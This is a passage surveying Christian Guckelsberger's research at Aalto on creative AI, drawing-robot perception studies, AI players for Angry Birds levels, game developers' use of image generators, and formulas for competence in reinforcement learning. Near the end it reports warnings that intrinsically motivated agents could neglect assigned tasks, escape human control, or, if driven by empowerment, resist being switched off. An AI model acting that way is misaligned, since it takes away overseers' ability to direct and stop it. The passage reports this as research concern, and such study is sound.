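In *On the Machine Condition and its Creative Expression*, Colton, Pease, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2020) accepted that no existing system had the intentional autonomy that some philosophers consider fundamental to human creativity. They suggested that machines could still make art about what happens to them without it. The paper won a best paper award at that year's International Conference on Computational Creativity.

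Part of the motivation was authenticity, because audiences are likely to find a poem about childbirth inauthentic if a program wrote it. In the paper's main example, a program is making pictures on a laptop in a public place when someone spills coffee on the laptop and it shuts down. When the program next runs, it detects that it is on a desktop computer and that its code has changed slightly. It could use the episode in a picture about transience, one of the paper's five proposed themes for machine existence. The others are learning, humanity, work and physicality. The spill could also illustrate how little control machines have over their work, since one clumsy person can end it.

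The authors required that the event really happen to the machine during its ordinary work. They saw little value in an artwork whose maker says it "suffers" when nobody is watching, because the maker has arranged the event to resemble a human feeling. They did not think a machine needed to be alive or conscious to have experiences worth expressing.

The coffee spill gives the program a real event to make art about, but no reason of its own to make it. People chose the themes and would write the code that turns a spill into a picture, so The Painting Fool's interrogator would not find the program's own reasons here either. The authors recognised that imposing a "condition" on machines raises a moral question, and hoped that machines might one day define their own.

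### Does a robot's body change how creative it seems?

Guckelsberger's next papers on the subject moved from whether machines are creative to whether people see them as creative. For *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021) searched eleven years of proceedings from the field's main conference for "embodiment" and related terms. They found 99 papers, many of which used the word only as a metaphor, and kept 36 for close study.

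They sorted the systems by type of body, from simulated bodies and physical robots to "organismic" bodies, which maintain themselves as living things do. Only four papers dealt with the organismic type, and only the 2017 paper applied it to machines. None of the 36 papers showed empirically, beyond a single system, how a body affects a machine's creativity or people's perception of it.

Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2022) set out an experimental method in *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* Researchers would vary the machine's body and how much of its work people see: the finished piece, the piece as it takes shape, or the machine making it. They would keep the creative process the same, for example by replaying recorded actions. Otherwise a new body might also change the work, and researchers couldn't tell which had affected the ratings.

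Pennanen and colleagues put the method into practice at Aalto in the summer of 2023. They told 60 participants that robots had drawn a set of still lifes autonomously. In reality a human artist had made the drawings, and two robots reproduced them from a script. One was a simple pen plotter and the other a jointed white robot arm, which looks more like a limb. Each participant rated two finished drawings, then two more after watching videos filmed from below so that the robot stayed hidden, and finally two that the robots drew in front of them. These are the average creativity ratings, out of 100:

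| What participants saw | Plotter | Arm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drawing | 49.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Drawing and video of it taking shape | 53.7 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Drawing and robot at work | 59.9 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

Ratings rose significantly at each stage, but the order of the stages may account for some of the increase, because by the last stage participants had more practice at rating and had spent longer looking at each drawing. Linkola and colleagues had advised randomising the order when the same people see several conditions. Pennanen and colleagues varied the order of the robots and drawings but kept the stages fixed, because people who had already watched a robot could not then judge a drawing on its own. They thought a fixed order would introduce less bias than a varied one, and recommended that later studies try separate groups.

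The researchers had expected the robot's shape to matter once people could see it, but found no significant effect. Participants found the arm more likeable and lifelike, yet rated the plotter slightly higher for creativity. The plotter was rated higher even when both robots were hidden, so the small difference probably came from the drawings or the way the robots made them. In Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, Pennanen says the robots were the biggest difficulty because the team had to keep everything else identical.

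The result does not rule out an effect of embodiment distance, because neither robot looks much like a person and participants might have judged a humanoid differently. The robots also had no goals that participants could have overlooked. Instead, most participants considered the robots creative, although both were only copying a person's drawings. The 2017 paper had also described this opposite case.

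## Research and posts in Finland since 2020

Guckelsberger moved to Finland in May 2020, two months after receiving his doctorate. Aalto professors Perttu Hämäläinen and Antti Oulasvirta had noticed his videogame demonstrations and, according to FCAI, spent two years persuading him to come. He joined them as a postdoctoral researcher at Aalto and FCAI.

Pandemic restrictions made Guckelsberger's start in Finland difficult, but he had to be on site for one project. At the Institute for Molecular Medicine Finland, part of the University of Helsinki, he worked with Vilja Pietiäinen and Peter Horvath on an image-based test for antibodies against the COVID-19 virus. He brought machine learning to the project and stayed involved until December 2022. In September 2025, his CV still listed a patent application and a journal article from the project as under review.

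Guckelsberger's postdoctoral contract was for three years, but he left it in April 2022 to become assistant professor in creative technologies, a tenure-track post in Aalto's computer science department. Since September 2025 he has also been an Academy Research Fellow, a competitive fellowship that the Research Council of Finland gives to early-career researchers. His Aalto profile still listed both posts at the end of November 2026.

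At FCAI he is a principal investigator in the Interactive AI programme, which Oulasvirta coordinates. According to FCAI's *Interactive AI*, its researchers model how people think and behave when they use computers, partly so that AI can adapt to what people want and need.

### The group and its money

Guckelsberger leads the Autotelic Interaction Research group at Aalto University. An autotelic activity is one that people do for its own sake. The group's research includes computer models of intrinsic motivation, AI for videogames, and studies of people who work with creative software, according to the university's *Autotelic Interaction Research*.

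His CV puts his external research funding at 1.937 million euros, which is the sum of four grants:

| Years | Subject | Funder | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | How people perceive image-making AI that has a body | Helsinki Institute for Information Technology | 17,500 |
| 2022–2025 | Next-generation models of intrinsic motivation | Research Council of Finland | 234,500 |
| 2025–2029 | Autotelic creative AI | Research Council of Finland | 1,145,000 |
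| 2025–2029 | Social intrinsic motivation | Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation | 540,000 |

The largest grant comes with the fellowship and includes money for commissioned art and public exhibitions. A visit to Monash University in Melbourne in late 2024 led to a collaboration on that project. Aalto University names two members of the social motivation project, M. Hussonnois and Marc Monfort. Monfort is a doctoral researcher who studies self-directed AI.

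The CV also lists Nadia Ady, a postdoctoral researcher working on artificial curiosity, and three doctoral students. Erik Lintunen models intrinsic motivation, Daniel Carter uses such models to represent computer users, and Niki Pennanen, who ran the drawing-robot experiment, studies how people perceive creative AI.

Two of Pennanen's 2026 papers with Guckelsberger continue that work without robots. One is about how evidence of the creative process affects people's judgement of image generators, and the other is about how much people feel a text is theirs when AI helped write it. An honourable mention for a paper on generating role-playing game quests with GPT language models was added to Guckelsberger's profile in September 2026.

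### AI players as stand-ins for people

In Finland, Guckelsberger could work with records of 95,266 players because the games company Rovio took part, whereas his London study of game levels had eight participants. In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) tried to predict two figures for each of the first 168 levels of Rovio's puzzle game Angry Birds Dream Blast.

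The pass rate measured difficulty. A player who needed four attempts at a level counted as 0.25, and one who never passed it counted as 0. The churn rate measured disengagement as the share of players who tried a level and then stopped playing for at least a week. The game is free and earns money from advertisements and in-game purchases, so Rovio loses income whenever a player leaves.

Shaghayegh Roohi and others had already built a first version. They trained an AI agent on each level by trial and error, let it play, and used 16 statistics about its performance to predict the human pass rate. To predict churn, they simulated a population of players who differed in skill, persistence and how easily they got bored. Simulated players who quit did not reach later levels, so the mix of players changed as the game went on.

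On the five levels with the lowest human pass rates, the agent won at most 0.6 per cent of its games. The 2021 study therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move and explores the promising ones most. The trained agent suggested moves for these simulations, and early rewards counted for more than late ones. The combination won between 15 and 60 per cent of its games on the same levels.

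The second change was to look at the agent's best games, because AI agents sometimes take far more moves than any person would, which distorts the average. Roohi and colleagues cut the 16 statistics to three: how often the agent passed the level, how many moves it had left and how many of the level's goals it cleared. They calculated moves left from the best 15 per cent of games and goals cleared from the best 5 per cent.

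They compared 12 combinations of agent, statistics and prediction method. The best combination predicted pass rates with a mean squared error of 0.0142, compared with 0.0189 for the best result of the older approach. A typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The changes made little difference to predictions of churn, where the earlier population simulation had already brought most of the improvement.

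Roohi and colleagues concluded that both changes consistently improved the predictions. In their figures, however, the agent that planned ahead predicted pass rates slightly worse than the old one when using the original 16 statistics, although it played the hard levels much better. The most accurate combination used data from both agents, because the slower planning agent had played only 20 games per level, too few to pick out its best 5 per cent of games.

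The researchers worked with only one game and did not compare their method with competing methods. The method also needs records of real players to learn from, so a studio could not use it in this form for an unreleased game. The method still reached the final of a European competition for AI in game development.

### "An adapt-or-die type of situation"

While that study used AI to test games, the next examined how using AI to make games affects people. In 2022, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 made it possible to produce a detailed picture from a written description. For *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation*, Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 professionals from the Finnish games industry about these image generators in November and December 2022.

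The participants came from 12 studios and had a median of 12 years in the industry. They included artists, art directors and designers. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers sorted the answers into 12 themes and 39 sub-themes. All participants had tried an image generator, and about a third used one daily, though mostly to explore what it could do.

Most were impressed, and most also worried that people would lose their jobs. They used the pictures mainly for inspiration and to show colleagues their ideas. Some team leads admitted that they now bypassed their artists at this stage, because the artists were busy or involving them was slow. One art director thought a studio might hire two or three concept artists instead of five. A chief executive said she would always pay a human rather than use a machine.

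Almost everyone described the generators as tools rather than creative partners, but they disagreed about the user's role. Many saw themselves as directing the AI. A narrative designer felt more like its assistant, fixing hands with too many fingers, and found it "heartbreaking" to hand over the core of an idea. A team lead thought artists would be "super happy" to paint over generated pictures. Whether the generators freed people from tedious work or took away work they enjoyed thus depended on which parts of the work they liked.

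More than half of the participants had ethical concerns, mostly because the companies had trained their systems on artists' work without paying for it. Yet more than half typed artists' names into their prompts. One senior art director avoided this by describing the brush strokes and lighting.

Guckelsberger and his co-authors called on lawmakers to secure fair payment for artists and to consider what happens when jobs lose their meaning. They also wrote that further advances in creative AI were "not only inevitable, but welcome", as long as they gave professionals more freedom and supported their well-being. The paper received an honourable mention at the CHI Play conference.

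The interviews show the industry in the first months after these tools became popular. One participant said pictures that had impressed him a month or two earlier already looked "really crappy". There were few participants, all volunteers, and nine were native Finnish speakers interviewed in English.

Guckelsberger co-authored *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025), which combined ten studies published up to June 2025. The researchers report that at least 7 per cent of all games on the online store Steam disclosed some use of AI-generated content, up from 1 per cent a year before, and they think the real share is higher.

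As in the 2022 findings, developers got the most from AI when looking for ideas, and they had to edit what it produced. The promised time savings depended on the task. Prototypes were often faster to make, but art teams found that generated backgrounds took as long to finish as before, and in one classroom exercise editing by hand was quicker. Ternar and colleagues also found that students were more willing than professionals to call AI a "teammate". Professionals tended to insist on "tool" when credit for the work was at stake.

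The synthesis is not fully independent of the interviews, because the 2023 interview study is one of the ten it covers and Guckelsberger and Annakaisa Kultima co-wrote both papers. Three of the other studies received the lowest rating. None of the studies followed developers over a long period, and all predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026. The conclusion that people must always finish the work is the most likely to be out of date.

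### Four kinds of competence

Several of the game professionals feared losing the satisfaction of using a skill. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan address this satisfaction in their self-determination theory, which holds that people's intrinsic motivation depends on meeting a few basic psychological needs, including competence.

Guckelsberger and three colleagues found that the theory's texts use "competence" for four different things, which they call effectance, skill use, task performance and capacity growth. Someone at a piano experiences effectance when they press a key and hear a note, and skill use when they get a chance to play or notice that they are playing. Task performance means playing a difficult piece well, and capacity growth means managing a piece that was too hard last month.

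In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), Lintunen, Ady and colleagues looked for mathematical versions of all four in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the formulas below, R is the reward, s the situation before an action, s′ the situation after it and g a goal. φ(s) is a simplified description of s that the agent has learned to make.

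For effectance, they chose the reward from a system called RIDE:

R = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The numerator measures how much the situation has changed, and the agent learns to ignore changes it can't control. N(s′) counts the agent's visits to the new situation, so the reward for the same change is half as large on the fourth visit as on the first. Robert White's original idea of effectance also required novelty, though recent versions of the theory have dropped that requirement.

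Skill use needs two formulas. The first, from Variational Intrinsic Control, rewards the agent for finding a good opportunity to use a skill:

R = log q(g | s₀, sₜ) − log p(g | s₀)

Here s₀ and sₜ are the situations at the start and end, p is the probability that the agent would choose this goal, and q is the probability of guessing the goal correctly from the start and end alone. Suppose an agent chooses among four goals with equal probability. If the ending makes the goal certain, q is 1 and the reward is log2 1 − log2 ¼, or 2 bits. If the ending gives no information about the goal, q is ¼ and the reward is zero. The agent therefore learns skills with recognisably different results, which is a form of empowerment.

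The second formula covers noticing that one is using a skill. It comes from a system called Diversity Is All You Need and keeps only the guess, based on the current situation:

R = log q(g | s′)

Task performance also has two parts. For doing well at a chosen task, Lintunen and colleagues use a system that imagines its own goals and earns more the closer it gets to them:

R = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

This takes no account of how difficult the task is. For that they turn to CURIOUS, a system that controls a robot arm. Its formula is not a reward but the probability of practising each of K kinds of task:

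p(i) = ε/K + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP(j)|

LP is learning progress, the rate at which the agent's success at a task is changing, and ε is the share of practice it divides equally among the tasks. With three tasks and an ε of 0.1, if success is rising by 0.3 at the first task, constant at the second and falling by 0.1 at the third, the agent practises them 71, 3 and 26 per cent of the time. It concentrates on tasks it is learning, returns to those it is forgetting and rarely practises those that are too easy or too hard.

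Learning progress also fits the part of capacity growth that concerns getting better at a skill. For gaining new skills, the paper uses a system from 2004:

R ∝ 1 − P(s′ | s, g) if s′ is a notable event, otherwise 0

P is roughly how strongly the agent expected its skill to cause the event. The agent gets a high reward when a light comes on unexpectedly, and the reward shrinks as the agent learns to switch the light on at will. This is the loosest match of the set. The agent gains a skill for each notable event, but automatically, not because the reward encourages it, and programmers decided which events were notable.

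Lintunen and colleagues see some support for treating competence as a single need, since learning progress fits three of the four facets. But they say it is unclear how effectance, for example, relates to the rest, so two experiments on "competence" might measure different things. They also use the formulas to identify requirements that the theory leaves unstated, such as a person's ability to tell their own effects from other changes.

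The paper shows that the four ideas can be made precise, but it does not test whether people are motivated in any of these ways. The researchers leave the necessary experiments to future work. In 2026, the same four researchers published an article in *Motivation and Emotion* on the related idea that people prefer challenges of the right difficulty.

### His views on creative AI

In the 2021 interview with FCAI, Guckelsberger said that computers that make art lack something fundamental, intrinsic motivation, even when people collect their work or mistake it for human work. He thought AI researchers had paid little attention to intrinsic motivation, and he expected research on it to help household robots and self-driving cars as well as game characters.

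In a talk at a 2025 workshop on machines that set their own goals, Guckelsberger argued more broadly that research on such machines and research on creativity are deeply intertwined. He proposed connecting the two fields by analysing concepts, expressing theories of creativity mathematically and running simulations, much as his group had done with competence.

He seems to have become more critical of AI's effect on creative work since 2023. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of his largest project, warns that systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney may flatten people's expression, motivation and skills because they mimic human creativity. The project will explore AI that doesn't learn from human examples and is creative in its own way. Artists will imagine good and bad futures with it, and exhibitions will give the public a say.

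*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) provides some evidence for the worry about motivation. People reported less intrinsic motivation for creative work they did with AI than for work they did without it (average scores of 4.08 and 4.93), and they rated their own creativity lower. But the study suggests that people lose interest because they feel less in charge of the process. If so, an AI with its own motives might not help and could make things worse.

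*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) agrees with Guckelsberger that today's systems lack intrinsic motivation, and regards reinforcement learning rewards as only a synthetic approximation of it. It also warns that an agent with genuine intrinsic motivation might prefer useless tasks to the ones people give it, and might escape human control. Guckelsberger and Salge had already noted in 2016 that a robot driven by empowerment would resist being switched off. Guckelsberger does not appear to have set out a general position on AI risk or safety, though the competence paper remarks that much current work on intrinsically motivated agents is not necessarily aligned with the goal of developing safe AI.

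Guckelsberger sits on two AI ethics bodies. In 2024 he joined the AI Ethics Advisory Board of FCAI, which organises public discussions on topics such as European AI regulation and how researchers should handle ethical questions in their projects. Since 2025 he has also served on a committee on the ethics of AI in research at the Finnish National Board on Research Integrity. The National Board issues the national principles for research with human participants, which the 2023 interview study followed.
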